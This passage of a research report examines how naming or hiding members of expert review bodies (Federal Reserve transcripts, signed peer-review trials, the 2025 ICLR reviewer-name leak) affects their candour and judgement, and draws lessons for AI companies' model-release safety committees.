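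Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Before recording over the tapes, they typed out what everyone had said and filed a copy. Most members believed the tapes were simply erased, and learned of these files in October 1993, when Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing it to be more open.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress that publishing the discussions would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He argued that members would stop trying out half-formed ideas if they knew the public would read them. But the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to new ones.

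The Federal Reserve case is an unusually good test of how attribution affects members, because their names and votes were already public and remained so. The main change was that members knew outsiders would eventually read what each of them had said. They had not chosen this change, and researchers can read what they said before and after they knew.

The transcripts also showed more disagreement than the published votes did. Meade (2005) used them in *The FOMC* and found that members formally dissented in 7.5% of votes but voiced disagreement about 30% of the time when they discussed short-term interest rates. She noted a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 9% of published decisions but 40% of private votes. A company that published only its review group's votes could give the same false impression of agreement.

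### Less open disagreement

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether Greenspan's prediction had come true, using transcripts from 1989 to 1997, about four years on either side of the change. In each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded before voting. Meade's data record 1,205 of these responses, each marked as agreement with Greenspan or a preference for a lower or higher rate.

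Meade and Stasavage report that members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The formal votes had been public all along and, as one would expect, did not change. Members also became less likely to object aloud and then vote in favour. Meade and Stasavage suggest that this reluctance may have let Greenspan's views dominate American policy.

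A weakness of the design is that it compares the same committee before and after the publication rule changed, when other things changed too. For example, the Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, and members may have had less to argue about in some years than in others.

### More preparation and less conversation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing members with one another. They reasoned that a newcomer has more of a reputation to build than someone with decades at the Fed, and so should react more strongly to publicity. Anything that affected the whole committee at once, such as a recession, would drop out of the comparison.

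They followed the 19 people who were members in late 1993, over the same years Meade and Stasavage had used. They measured what each person talked about using software that sorts text into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. They also counted words, questions, statements and numbers.

They studied the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present views of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal and to one another, with less chance to prepare. The table gives the main changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. "Newcomers" shows how much more a new member changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed.

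| Measure | All members | Newcomers, relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, discussion of the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, discussion of policy | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made, discussion of policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, discussion of policy | −29% | −52% |

Members brought more data and spoke longer, but they asked fewer questions and replied to one another less. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in the prepared part of the meeting and a narrower range in the policy discussion. Hansen and colleagues interpret the wider range as discipline, meaning that people prepare more when outsiders can judge their work, and the narrower range as conformity. The averages for all members are less reliable than the comparison of newcomers with veterans, partly because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short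 interjections.

The evidence for a loss of dissent is weaker than the evidence for a loss of back-and-forth discussion. Judging by their choice of topics, newcomers became about 3.5% more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, but the committee as a whole showed no significant change. When Hansen and colleagues applied their method to the hand-marked disagreements that Meade and Stasavage had used, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

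To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. They counted a member as influential if other influential members later took up the same topics, much as a search engine ranks a page by the links it gets from other important pages. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, including influence over Greenspan. From one meeting to the next, the gain ranged from about 1% to 12%, depending on the measure.

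Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity, though they acknowledge that their results do not show that interest-rate decisions improved. Their conclusion is plausible, but committee members can take up a topic because it is fashionable as well as because it is important.

Some of the argument may also have moved to private conversations. Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed officials settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. He points out that governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993. Regional presidents cast 72 in that later period. The governors work in the same buildings as the chair, who used to visit them one by one before meetings.

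Publishing the transcripts cannot easily explain the whole decline, because votes were already public before 1993. Hansen and colleagues also found that their main results grew stronger when they left out the governors, so private talks with the chair probably do not explain those results. Still, a company that began recording its safety meetings should expect some of the frankest discussion to move outside them.

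### Why watching an expert can backfire

Prat, one of the three researchers, had earlier argued in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that openness can make an expert's advice worse. He argues that seeing the results of an expert's actions helps the employer, but that seeing the actions as well can lead the expert to ignore useful evidence.

His example works with any yes-or-no judgement. Suppose an economist has to predict whether inflation will rise, and the chance of a rise is 50%. Half of all economists are good and half are weak, and none of them know which they are. Good economists always recognise a coming rise, but when no rise is coming, their evidence is no better than a coin toss, as weak economists' evidence always is. Each economist only wants to be thought good.

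Suppose first that the employer sees both the prediction and the result, and expects economists to report their evidence honestly. The employer would then put the chance that the economist is good at:

| Prediction | Inflation rises | Inflation does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| A rise | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| No rise | 0 | 1/2 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. If inflation does not rise, both predictions leave the economist's reputation at one half.
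2. If inflation does rise, having predicted it helps the economist's reputation, and having missed it ruins it.
3. An economist whose evidence points to no rise therefore does better by predicting one anyway.
4. The employer works this out and stops learning anything from the prediction, which is now right only half the time.

Now suppose the employer learns only whether the prediction was right. The employer's estimate of the chance that the economist is good rises to 3/5 after a right prediction and falls to 1/3 after a wrong one. (Prat's paper gives the second figure as 2/5, but his assumptions imply 1/3.) The economist does best by following the evidence, because that makes the prediction right as often as possible, which is 5/8 of the time. The employer also learns something about the economist's ability.

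The result holds only if one answer makes an expert look much cleverer than the other. If good economists were also right at least three-quarters of the time when no rise was coming, they could report honestly without much harm to their reputations, and the employer would gain by seeing the prediction. Prat's argument therefore gives a reason to ask which answer makes an expert look good, but it does not justify secrecy in general.

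He also shows that letting the employer see the expert's action does more harm when the results are hard to see, because only the fear of being proved wrong keeps the expert honest. This supports a delay like the Fed's, which gives the public time to find out how a decision turned out before reading who argued for it. *Costly transparency* (2012), which extends the theory, indicates that when people are already fairly sure of the answer, the employer never does best by seeing both the action and its result.

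Openness can also discourage members from changing position. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, models a committee whose members pool what they know when their discussions are private. When outsiders can see both the discussion and the votes, members stick to their first views, because switching would be a public admission that they were mistaken. The less able members do so even if they have come to think their first view is wrong.

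### How far a release committee resembles the Fed

A group that approves AI models has much in common with the Fed's committee. In both, a few experts review a lot of technical evidence, discuss it under uncertainty and advise a powerful leader. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred policy change is reflected almost one-for-one in the final decision, while other members' preferences have little effect. Hansen and colleagues also describe Greenspan's committee as close to an advisory body. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also advisory and has a powerful chair.

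At the Fed, newcomers reacted most strongly to the publication of transcripts, and almost everyone who reviews advanced AI models is new to the work by the Fed's standards. Publishing transcripts at an AI company might therefore have larger effects than it did at the Fed, leading reviewers to prepare better but challenge one another less.

The results of AI reviewers' decisions can be harder to judge than those of the Fed's. Everyone can eventually see inflation and unemployment figures, though economists argue about what caused them. If an AI company releases a dangerous model, the harm may become obvious, but if it holds a model back, nobody may ever learn whether the reviewers were right. By Prat's reasoning, this makes it riskier to publish each reviewer's recommendation. Reviewers might object to too many models in a company that admires people who spot hidden dangers, or approve too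 many where managers complain about false alarms.

Fed policymakers and reviewers at an AI company also face pressure from different people. A full term is 14 years for a Fed governor and five for a regional president, so the studies are mainly about how members want to look to outsiders such as politicians and future employers. Reviewers at an AI company depend on executives who may already be in the room or read the minutes. Publishing the discussion would add a public audience, which might encourage reviewers to resist the executives, or might make them more careful with both audiences. We can't tell which from the Fed studies, because no comparable employer was pressing the committee for a particular answer.

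Delayed publication would also work less well for AI. Five years is a reasonable wait for a record of interest-rate decisions, but by then an AI company would have replaced its model many times. A shorter delay would be more useful to outsiders, but many of the same people would still be working together when the record came out. The company would also have to remove anything that could help someone build a weapon, and outsiders would have to trust it not to remove embarrassing passages too.

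The Bank of England's compromise looks easier to copy. Its committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and members read out prepared statements of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues think this keeps most of the benefit, since members still have to prepare a case that will stand up to scrutiny but can change their minds in private.

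An AI company could ask each reviewer to write a short signed assessment before the group meets, and leave the discussion itself unrecorded. An auditor or regulator could read the assessments, while the public would see the group's reasons and any dissents, without names. The company could also hold a secret ballot and tell its executives only the totals. Colleagues who heard the discussion could often guess who had voted against a release. But executives would know less about how each reviewer voted when deciding whom to reappoint, if they stayed out of the meeting and could not read the signed assessments.

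## Trials of signed and anonymous peer review

Scientific journals have run randomised trials of reviewer anonymity, but nobody appears to have run similar trials with company boards or government committees. In peer review, an editor asks outside experts whether the journal should publish a manuscript. Since the 1990s, several editors have randomly assigned reviewers either to sign their reports or to remain anonymous, then compared the two groups. Because assignment was random, these trials give clearer evidence than the before-and-after studies of the Federal Reserve.

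Signing a review ties a named person to a particular judgment, so the trials are most relevant to a company deciding whether to show each reviewer's recommendation to the team under review. They are less relevant to whether a company should publish a list of members.

### Who is hidden from whom

Most journals use single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote a manuscript but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review neither side knows the other's identity, and in signed review both do. "Open peer review" is a looser term. *What is open peer review?*, a systematic review of the term's definitions, found that about a third of the definitions required only that authors and reviewers know each other's names, while almost a quarter also required the journal to publish the reports.

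*The present and future of peer review* points out that signing reports and publishing them are separate choices. In *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) analyzed 18,525 reviews from five journals, written before and during a change to publishing reports. They found no significant fall in reviewers' willingness to take part. They did not assign journals at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that an AI company could publish its reviewers' reasons without losing many of them.

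Seven randomised trials had tested signed review by 2016. They differed in who learned the reviewers' names:

| Journal | Published | Who learned the names of signing reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ | 1998 | The other reviewer of the same manuscript |
| BMJ | 1998 | Authors (of a test manuscript with planted errors) |
| BMJ | 1999 | Authors |
| National Medical Journal of India | 1999 | The other reviewer |
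| British Journal of Psychiatry | 2000 | Authors |
| BMJ | 2010 | The public; the comparison group signed for authors only |
| Journal of the Danish Medical Association | 2012 | Authors |

The editors chose the reviewers and knew their names, so none of the trials tested what happens when reviewers are anonymous to the person who makes the final decision.

### The combined results

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues combined the results of these trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016). They left out the 2010 BMJ trial because it had no anonymous group.

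Signed reviews were slightly better, by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). At the BMJ, where scores on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 0.7, that would be about 0.1 points. The journal's researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

Bruce and colleagues found no clear change in the time reviewers spent, though most of the interval lay on the side of more time. The largest effect of signing was to reduce recommendations to reject, with an odds ratio of 0.56 (interval 0.33 to 0.94).

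An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. Suppose half of anonymous reviewers would reject a manuscript:

1. The odds of rejection are 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1.
2. Signing multiplies the odds by 0.56, giving 0.56.
3. Converting back to a share gives 0.56 divided by 1.56, or about 36%.

The ends of the interval correspond to 25% and 48%, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. If only 20% of anonymous reviewers would reject, the same odds ratio implies that about 12% of signing reviewers would.

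The trials also disagreed about rejection. Bruce and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the variation between trials reflected real differences rather than chance, so a company should not expect its own reviewers to match the average.

### The main trials of signing for authors

In the first weeks of 1998, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues chose two reviewers for each of 125 consecutive manuscripts at the BMJ (*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, 1999). They asked one reviewer from each pair, picked at random, to reveal their identity to the manuscript's authors. Two editors then scored each review without knowing whether its reviewer had been asked to do so, on criteria such as how well the reviewer had dealt with the study's methods and supported criticisms.

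The British Journal of Psychiatry asked its reviewers whether they would take part in a trial, then decided at random for each review whether to tell the authors the reviewer's name. It received 358 reviews over 18 months. Signed reviews were a little more courteous and took about 25 minutes longer.

| Trial | Quality out of 5, signed v anonymous | Advice to reject, signed v anonymous |
|---|---|---|
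| BMJ, 1999 | 3.09 v 3.06 | 40% v 48% |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | 3.35 v 3.14 | 18% v 33% |
| Journal of the Danish Medical Association, 2012 | 3.34 v 3.28 | 2.5% v 15% |

The difference in review quality was statistically significant only at the psychiatry journal, where it was 0.21 points, about half of what the researchers had said would matter. Reviewers who signed rejected fewer manuscripts in all three trials, although the difference at the BMJ could easily have been due to chance.

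According to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, the BMJ adopted open peer review in 1999 based on its trial. The British Journal of Psychiatry had the more favourable result, yet *Open versus blind peer review* lists it among the journals that still hide reviewers' names from authors. The evidence on quality was too weak to decide the question, and the BMJ's researchers said their main reasons were ethical. They thought it unjust for anonymous reviewers to judge authors whose names they knew.

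The BMJ also asked authors to score the reviews before they knew whether the journal would accept their work. Authors gave reviews that recommended rejection an average score of 2.65 and other reviews 3.20, while editors scored the two kinds about equally. An AI company that asks product teams for feedback on its safety reviewers should expect the same bias and keep that feedback out of decisions about pay and reappointment.

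### Signing for the whole world

By the end of 1999, BMJ reviewers were signing the reports they wrote for authors, and the journal wanted to know what would happen if anyone could read them. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) compared reviewers who expected only the authors to see their report with reviewers who knew it might appear online beside the published paper.

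Reviews that might be published did not differ significantly from the others in quality or advice, but reviewers spent an average of 182 minutes on them instead of 157. They might have used the extra 25 minutes to check facts or to word their reviews carefully, but we can't tell which from the trial.

Reviewers in this trial learned which group they were in only after agreeing to take part, and none withdrew. They had all accepted that strangers might read their reports, so the people most nervous about this had probably already declined. A company that published its reviewers' assessments after recruiting them privately might provoke a stronger reaction from them.

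### How many reviewers refuse

Critics of disclosure often predict that good people will decline to serve. The trials give some idea of how many:

| Trial | Invitation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Journal of General Internal Medicine, 1990 | Sign if you wish | 43% signed |
| BMJ, 1999 | Review this manuscript, signed or anonymously | 35% declined to sign; 23% declined even anonymously |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | Join a trial in which authors may learn your name | 11% refused; 13% did not reply |
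| BMJ, 2010 | Review this manuscript; your signed report may appear online | 55% declined |

Most of the 55% refusal rate may have nothing to do with publicity. Reviewers also decline because they are busy, and this trial had no comparison group that received an ordinary invitation. The BMJ's 1999 trial did have such a group, and asking reviewers to sign raised refusals by 12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.2 to 24). Only nine of the 44 people who declined to sign gave opposition to open review as their main reason. Neither of the BMJ's 1998 trials found a significant effect on refusals.

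People also object to signed review more often in surveys than in practice. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites a survey in which 75% of respondents favoured anonymity for reviewers and 17% opposed it. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans noted from their earlier work that more reviewers say they would refuse a hypothetical change than actually refuse once it is introduced.

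Losing reviewers who refuse to sign may not lower the quality of the remaining reviews. At the British Journal of Psychiatry, reviewers who had declined to join the trial kept reviewing anonymously, and their 57 reports scored 2.78 on average, worse than both groups in the trial. Perhaps careless reviewers are more likely to dislike signing, or perhaps people try harder when they know they are in an experiment.

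People who refuse to be named are easier to replace at a medical journal than at an AI company. BMJ editors identified four candidate reviewers for each manuscript, but the 1999 trial still had to drop 11 of its 125 manuscripts because the editors could not get two suitable reviews in time. If only a few dozen people are qualified in a field, as may be true of biological weapons, losing 12% of them could leave a company without the one specialist it needs.

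Signing seems to have caused few personal conflicts. The BMJ sent reviewers and authors a yellow card for confidentially reporting any harm from open review, and received one report in almost five years. But van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans suggested that general medicine has so many reviewers that feuds are less likely than in a small field. The Danish trial took place in a much smaller medical community, and 26% of its named reviewers found it unpleasant that authors knew who they were.

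### Fewer rejections: fairness or timidity

The fall in rejections has two plausible explanations. Having to sign may make reviewers fairer by discouraging them from rejecting good work out of rivalry or laziness. Or it may make them reluctant to reject seriously flawed work, because the author could one day judge their grant applications.

In one of the BMJ's 1998 trials, Godlee and colleagues sent 420 reviewers a paper with weaknesses planted in it and received 221 reports. Reviewers commented on an average of only two of the weaknesses, whether or not they signed. If fear of the paper's authors made reviewers keep quiet about flaws, those who signed should have mentioned fewer.

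This is more reassuring about what reviewers report than about what they recommend. A reviewer can list every flaw and still soften the verdict, and the psychiatry trial is consistent with this. About a quarter of reviewers in each group recommended publishing the manuscript unchanged, but those who signed were less likely to reject it outright and more likely to ask for revisions. In Denmark, anonymous and named reviewers were also equally willing to accept a manuscript without changes, but anonymous reviewers rejected more.

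In a journal, asking for revisions may well be better advice than rejection, because authors can fix many flaws and the editor sees the manuscript again. A reviewer at an AI company might similarly recommend releasing a model with extra safeguards instead of holding it back. That is sound advice if the safeguards work and somebody checks them before release. Otherwise, it lets the reviewer avoid an unpopular answer while appearing careful.

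The trials can't show which explanation is right, because none of the researchers checked whether the rejected manuscripts deserved rejection. Bruce and colleagues found no study that compared reviewers' recommendations to reject with the quality of the work after publication. Most of the trials used a scoring system that measures how thorough, constructive and well supported a review is, but not whether the reviewer was correct.

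If a journal's reviewers are too harsh, a good paper appears later or somewhere else, and if they are too lenient, other scientists can criticise the paper in print. If an AI company's reviewers are too lenient, the model may do serious harm before anyone can withdraw it. A company should therefore worry more about timidity than a journal does, even if it thinks fairness is the more likely explanation.

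By a rough calculation, signing could double the chance that reviewers let a dangerous model through. Suppose three reviewers judge the model independently, each has an even chance of objecting, and one objection stops the release. All three would let it through 12.5% of the time. If signing lowered each reviewer's chance of objecting to 36%, as in the earlier example, they would do so about 26% of the time. This assumes that signing makes reviewers as lenient towards dangerous models as towards the average manuscript. If signing mainly stops them from rejecting sound work, the risk would hardly change.

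If reviewers still list the flaws but soften their recommendation, the people who decide on a release should read the findings too. An executive who sees only "release with conditions" would not know what flaws the reviewer had found.

### Hiding reviewers from one another

Members of an oversight body may fear their colleagues more than the people they review, especially if one of those colleagues is eminent. In one of the BMJ's 1998 trials, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans showed a reviewer's name to the manuscript's other reviewer and found no difference large enough to matter to an editor. But those reviewers wrote separate reports. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) provided a better test in 2022, because its reviewers discuss each paper on an online forum before the conference decides whether to accept it.

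Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, randomly split the papers and reviewers into two halves. The three or four reviewers of each paper could see one another's names in only one half. In both halves, authors never learned the reviewers' names, but the meta-reviewer, who decided whether to accept the paper, always knew them. Each half ended up with 289 reviewers and more than 300 papers.

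Reviewers posted slightly more when they were anonymous, an average of 0.53 posts per paper against 0.46. Rastogi and colleagues' preprint gives the increase as about 10%, though the figures work out at 14%. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the share of reviewers who posted anything was about the same in both halves.

Junior researchers posted equally often whether anonymous or named. The difference came from professors and other senior researchers, who averaged 0.49 posts when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Rastogi and colleagues call this surprising, and one might indeed expect junior researchers to gain most from anonymity. Senior researchers may have been more reluctant to argue with colleagues they knew, or may have felt that their name already gave their view enough weight.

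Seniority did seem to affect the decisions. Rastogi and colleagues checked, for papers with both senior and junior reviewers, whose original score was closest to the outcome. When reviewers could see one another's names, a senior reviewer alone was closest for 50% of papers and a junior one for 25%. When names were hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. The difference in seniors' advantage between the two conditions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several comparisons. By chance, seniors also had a slightly larger share of the review assignments in the half with visible names (63% against 60%), which may explain a little of the difference.

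The trial supports the common worry that committee members defer to rank. Even if the effect is real, it may not have made the decisions worse. Senior reviewers may be right more often, and colleagues who know who is speaking can give expertise its proper weight.

Some conference organisers fear that anonymous reviewers will be rude to one another. Rastogi and colleagues had a language model rate the politeness of every post, and the two halves scored almost the same, 3.73 and 3.71 out of 5. The ratings were fairly unreliable, since the model often scored the same post differently on a second try. But in a survey, reviewers in the two halves rated their discussions about equally professional.

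About 7% of survey respondents, 12 of 167, said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see one another's names. All but one were referring to other venues. Some described reviewers who had an undisclosed connection to a paper's authors and gave them the other reviewers' names, so that the authors could press those reviewers for a good score. Fewer than a quarter of those invited responded, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to do so, so 7% is not a reliable estimate of how common this is. The responses do show that when reviewers are named only to one another, every reviewer has to keep the names secret. A fault in the reviewing software can also reveal names, as happened at the ICLR conference in 2025.

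Members of a standing committee can't be anonymous to one another when they meet, but the committee can circulate their written assessments without names beforehand. Everyone then reads the arguments before learning which came from the most senior person. Some UAI respondents suggested revealing the names after the discussion, which would let members give credit and ask follow-up questions.

### From journals to standing committees

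Researchers have run few new trials of signed review since 2016. Ross-Hellauer and Horbach, who had reviewed the recent evidence, complained in *Lack of experimentation has stalled the debate on open peer review* (2024) that people discuss open review more in theory than in practice. *The academic impact of Open Science* (Klebel, Traag and colleagues, 2025) found 485 studies of open science, only 16 of them on open forms of evaluation.

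The broadest recent survey, Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised January 2026), covers 52 experiments in working review systems. Boudreau concludes that rule changes often affect how reviewers behave but have little effect on their central judgements, which depend mostly on who the reviewers are and what they know. Bruce and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the final manuscript by 0.58 on the standardised scale, although both trials took place at one Spanish journal. For an AI company, choosing the right experts may matter more than deciding whether they sign. This is an argument for a public roster, since it lets outsiders check the choice.

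Boudreau also finds that peer review is better at screening out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. This is mildly encouraging for an oversight body that has to stop dangerous releases, though a dangerous model may not look obviously worse than a safe one.

Applying the trials to companies requires care because the pressure to be agreeable is probably stronger there. Journal reviewers are outsiders who judge one manuscript and go back to their own jobs, while members of a safety group may face the same colleagues every week. A journal's editor usually has little stake in whether a particular paper appears, but the executives who employ the safety group may badly want to release a model.

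Anonymity is also harder to keep in a small group. An author who receives a hostile review in general medicine could suspect hundreds of people, but a product team that knows a six-person committee has one cybersecurity expert can guess who objected to the product's security. Withholding signatures would then protect members much less than it protected the reviewers in these trials, so the benefits of anonymity would be smaller.

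An AI company could run its own trial by giving its reviewers mock safety reports with known flaws, as Godlee and colleagues did with a scientific paper, and telling a random half that the product team would see their names. Counting how many reviewers noticed each flaw and how many recommended against release would help to show whether being named makes reviewers fairer or more timid. The BMJ calculated that it needed 95 manuscripts to detect a meaningful difference, far more than the number of major models a company releases in a year. But Microsoft reviews hundreds of sensitive uses of AI a year, so a large company may already have enough reviewers and cases for a useful trial.

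## The 2025 leak of reviewers' names at the ICLR conference

In November 2025, a software fault exposed the names of thousands of AI researchers who had reviewed papers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest conferences in machine learning. They had agreed to review on the understanding that authors would not learn who they were, and the conference was still deciding which papers to accept. In the peer-review trials, by contrast, editors had told reviewers in advance who would see their names.

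Anyone can read ICLR's submissions, reviews and discussions between authors and reviewers online. ICLR hides authors' names during review and reveals them at the end, even for rejected papers, but it keeps reviewers anonymous. About four people review each paper. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then recommends a decision based on the reviews and discussion.

### The leak

ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences share. The fault exposed the authors, reviewers and area chairs of more than ten thousand submissions, which ICLR put at 45% of the conference. (It later counted 19,525 valid submissions, so the percentage must refer to a larger total.) This timeline follows the organisers' account, in US Eastern time:

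| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November | Authors receive their reviews; some people may already know of the fault |
| 27 November, 10:09 am | ICLR learns of the fault and alerts OpenReview |
| 11:10 am | OpenReview fixes it |
| 12:09 pm | ICLR learns that a file on 10,000 submissions is circulating |
| 4:30 pm | ICLR stops all editing of reviews |
| 28 November, 5:30 am | ICLR finds that someone has posted comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers |
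| 9:30 pm | OpenReview finishes restoring the reviews to an earlier version |
| 11:00 pm | ICLR finishes assigning new area chairs |
| 1 December | All known public copies of the file are offline |

OpenReview fixed the fault about an hour after ICLR reported it, but by then people were already sharing the names. ICLR also heard that some people might have used the fault since 11 November, so it could not tell which score changes in the previous two weeks were honest.

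### Threats, bribes and collusion

ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. It also learned of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. In a retrospective the following March, ICLR added that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores, and that many of the cases it investigated involved people from outside the ICLR community.

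The leak provides more direct evidence of pressure on reviewers than the AI companies' history does, because people approached named reviewers about decisions that were still open. But neither of ICLR's accounts reports how many reviewers received threats or offers, how large the bribes were, or how many reviewers gave in. Both accounts also come from organisers who had to justify a drastic response.

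### Resetting the reviews

The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers and area chairs, but decided that this would create an unreasonable amount of work and disrupt other conferences. They took three steps instead:

1. They froze the discussion, so that nobody could influence reviewers any further.
2. They gave every paper a new area chair, whose name was not in the leaked file for that paper.
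3. They returned all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion began, which removed any change that a threat or bribe might have produced.

The new area chairs had to read the original reviews and the interrupted discussion, then judge how the discussion would probably have ended. ICLR gave them until 6 January, put them in groups of three to consult on hard cases, and let them ask for a smaller workload. ICLR also banned the person who spread the names and rejected the papers of ICLR members who harassed reviewers or tried to collude.

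The reset also erased scores that reviewers had honestly revised. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, examined the previous year's scores for papers that reached a decision. Reviewers had raised 30% of their ratings after the first round and lowered 1.5%. If 2026 was similar, many authors who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase, although the new area chair could still read the exchange.

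Losing those changes may not have made the decisions worse. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated score changes of the same kind without giving the reviewers new information about the papers. The simulated reviewers agreed with one another more, but the list of accepted papers became slightly less accurate. Real reviewers, however, may learn something from an author's reply.

ICLR reported afterwards that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that its approach had worked. The conference accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, compared with 40% to 43% in the three previous years by Arbuzov and colleagues' count. These figures are reassuring about the conference as a whole but are weak evidence about individual papers. If bribes had changed fifty decisions, the effect would be too small to see in the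 totals.

### Other conferences

The fault affected other conferences too, but the damage depended on how far each had got with its reviewing. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology, had finalised nearly all its reviews by 27 November. According to the *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), the organisers replaced senior staff on nine papers to reduce the risk of retaliation, though they had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names. They also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers if the earlier reviewers' names had leaked.

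Disclosing names seems to do the most harm while a decision is still open, which supports a company keeping them private until the decision is final. However, waiting doesn't remove the risk of retaliation, because an author who resubmits a paper, or a team that comes back with its next model, may face the same reviewers again.

The conferences had promised anonymity but relied on OpenReview's software to provide it. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, said in *To Our Reviewers* (2025) that it would double its donation to OpenReview to pay for more staff, better security audits and rewards for people who report faults. NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* (2025) announced a donation of $500,000. An AI company with an anonymous committee has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since calendar invitations, mailing lists and document permissions can reveal the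 members.

### A broken promise and a published roster

The leak gives a company a good reason to conceal who is reviewing a model before its release. It is weaker evidence against publishing a list of members, because the leaked file did much more than name ICLR's reviewers. It linked people to particular papers, so anyone could look up the scores they had given.

The reviewers also had no chance to prepare. If ICLR had told them at the start that authors would see their names, some would have declined to review, others would have worded their criticism more carefully, and the organisers could have made rules about contact with authors. Reviewers who have agreed to sign their reviews seem to have had far less trouble, at least at the BMJ.

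Still, people would have had as much reason to bribe a reviewer whose name was public from the start, and more time to do it. Medical journals may have avoided this problem because less depends on one paper or because authors can submit to other journals. A company that publishes its roster should therefore give members a simple way to report when outsiders or colleagues approach them, and should record who contacted them about a pending decision.

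Some researchers responded to the leak by calling for an end to anonymity on both sides. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this might affect authors, many of whom reviewers could already identify from papers posted online. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions, and rose more steeply when the authors were identifiable. The extra advantage was small, at most about 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and authors who post early may differ in other ways. ICLR kept both sides anonymous during review for 2027. An AI company can't make itself anonymous in the same way, because its reviewers will nearly always know whose model they are judging.

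### Poor reviews behind anonymity

A week before the leak, ICLR was dealing with complaints about its anonymous reviewers. Authors had received reviews that made false claims and cited papers that did not exist, and many people suspected that reviewers had had AI write them. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had generated 21% of the conference's reviews. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

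Anonymity may not have caused the poor reviews, since signing made reviews only slightly better in the randomised trials. But it did protect the reputations of careless reviewers. ICLR's organisers still knew their names, and warned that they would punish people who posted very poor reviews, including by rejecting their own papers.

ICML carried out a similar threat in 2026. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of them. Enforcing the rule did not require the public to know who the reviewers were. Such checks probably miss many people, though. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway.

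Publishing the reviews without reviewers' names provided another check. ICLR acknowledged that because anyone could read its reviews, researchers had spotted problems visible only across thousands of them. Some evidence also suggests that public reviews are more careful. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used AI to compare reviews from ICLR, which publishes all of them, with reviews from NeurIPS, which publishes them mainly for accepted papers. It rated ICLR's reviews about 6.5% more correct, though the two conferences differ in more than their publication rules.

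An AI company that published its committee's opinions unsigned would face a further difficulty, because the writing itself can identify the author.

### Identifying reviewers from their writing

Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested whether software could link an anonymous review to a paper by the same person. They needed reviews whose authors they already knew, so they took 298 signed reviews from the publishing platform F1000 and removed the names. The software compared each review's subject matter and writing style with those of a pool of papers from the same broad field, typically 414 papers.

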